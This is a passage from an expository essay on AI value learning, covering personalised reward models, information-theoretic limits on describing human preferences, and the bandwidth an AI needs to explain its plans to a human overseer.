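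When language models simulated users, five answers were enough for the personalised reward model to beat a standard one. With real users, the personalised replies won 67% of comparisons against GPT-4o's default replies. Shenfeld and colleagues report matching the standard approach's performance with up to 30 times fewer answers. *LoRe* (2025) uses a similar decomposition and also adapts to new users with little data. It predicted their preferences more accurately than the methods it was compared with and remained effective as the number of users grew.

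Twenty answers carry at most 20 bits. If everyone alive gave 20, the total would be 1.6 × 10^11 bits, or 20 gigabytes, and it would grow in proportion to the number of people, not its square. But personalisation avoids disagreement without resolving it. One user can have formal replies and another casual ones, but a town must either build a road or not. Someone must choose a rule for combining the residents' preferences, such as a majority vote or a sum that gives more weight to strong feelings, and the residents' answers about the road don't determine that rule.

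### Why few dimensions need not mean a short description

As with the single direction for "elephant", one dimension can represent something very complex. If the only base function is V itself, a single weight of 1 describes a person's values exactly, but a program for that base function still takes K(V) bits. A reward function can also have 1,000 dimensions and a short program. For example, "Add up the number of healthy people in each of these 1,000 districts" has one feature per district, all defined by the same rule.

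In PReF, the 20 answers identify a user's weights, while the base functions hold most of the information about what makes a response good. The 40 leading directions in the principal-component experiment also need a long description. Each is a list of 2,048 numbers, so at eight bits per number the 40 directions take about 80 kilobytes, not counting the model that produces the inputs. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that many different sets of base functions and weights give exactly the same rewards, so PReF's base functions may not correspond to separate values such as honesty or kindness.

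*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* proposes a test. If values have about ten dimensions, a learner's predictions should improve quickly over the first 150 or so comparisons and slowly after that. This result would show that the learner needed only a few numbers to predict the answers to those comparisons, but not how many bits the underlying features contain.

These methods could also miss dimensions that matter. They find what varies in the data, so they would miss anything that is the same in every case, such as consciousness in Arbital's example. A dimension that explains 0.01% of the variation in ratings of chatbot replies could also matter enormously when a machine chooses between possible futures.

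### When a machine makes finer distinctions than people

*Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (Nixon, 2026) gives a different limit on communication, which depends on how finely two agents can distinguish situations rather than on how many objectives they have. In one small simulated world, an agent with 16 memory states could tell apart 781 kinds of history, while an agent with only one could tell apart 289. If all kinds are about equally common, the first agent has to send at least log2(781/289), or about 1.4, bits per step. Below that rate, the second agent confuses some situations that the first would treat differently, however they encode the messages. Under further assumptions, the extra communication needed for greater accuracy grows only with log(1/ε).

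Nixon applies this to human feedback, but the theorem concerns an agent that makes finer distinctions sending messages to one that makes coarser ones. It fits an AI explaining its plans to a human overseer better than a person teaching an AI their values. The minimum can be much lower when some situations are far more common than others. In the same simulated world, it fell to 0.08 bits per step when the agents followed sensible policies instead of acting at random. Nobody can yet calculate the minimum for a person and a real AI system, because that would require counting the situations each can tell apart. Many of those distinctions may also make no difference to what people value, so an overseer would not need to hear about them.
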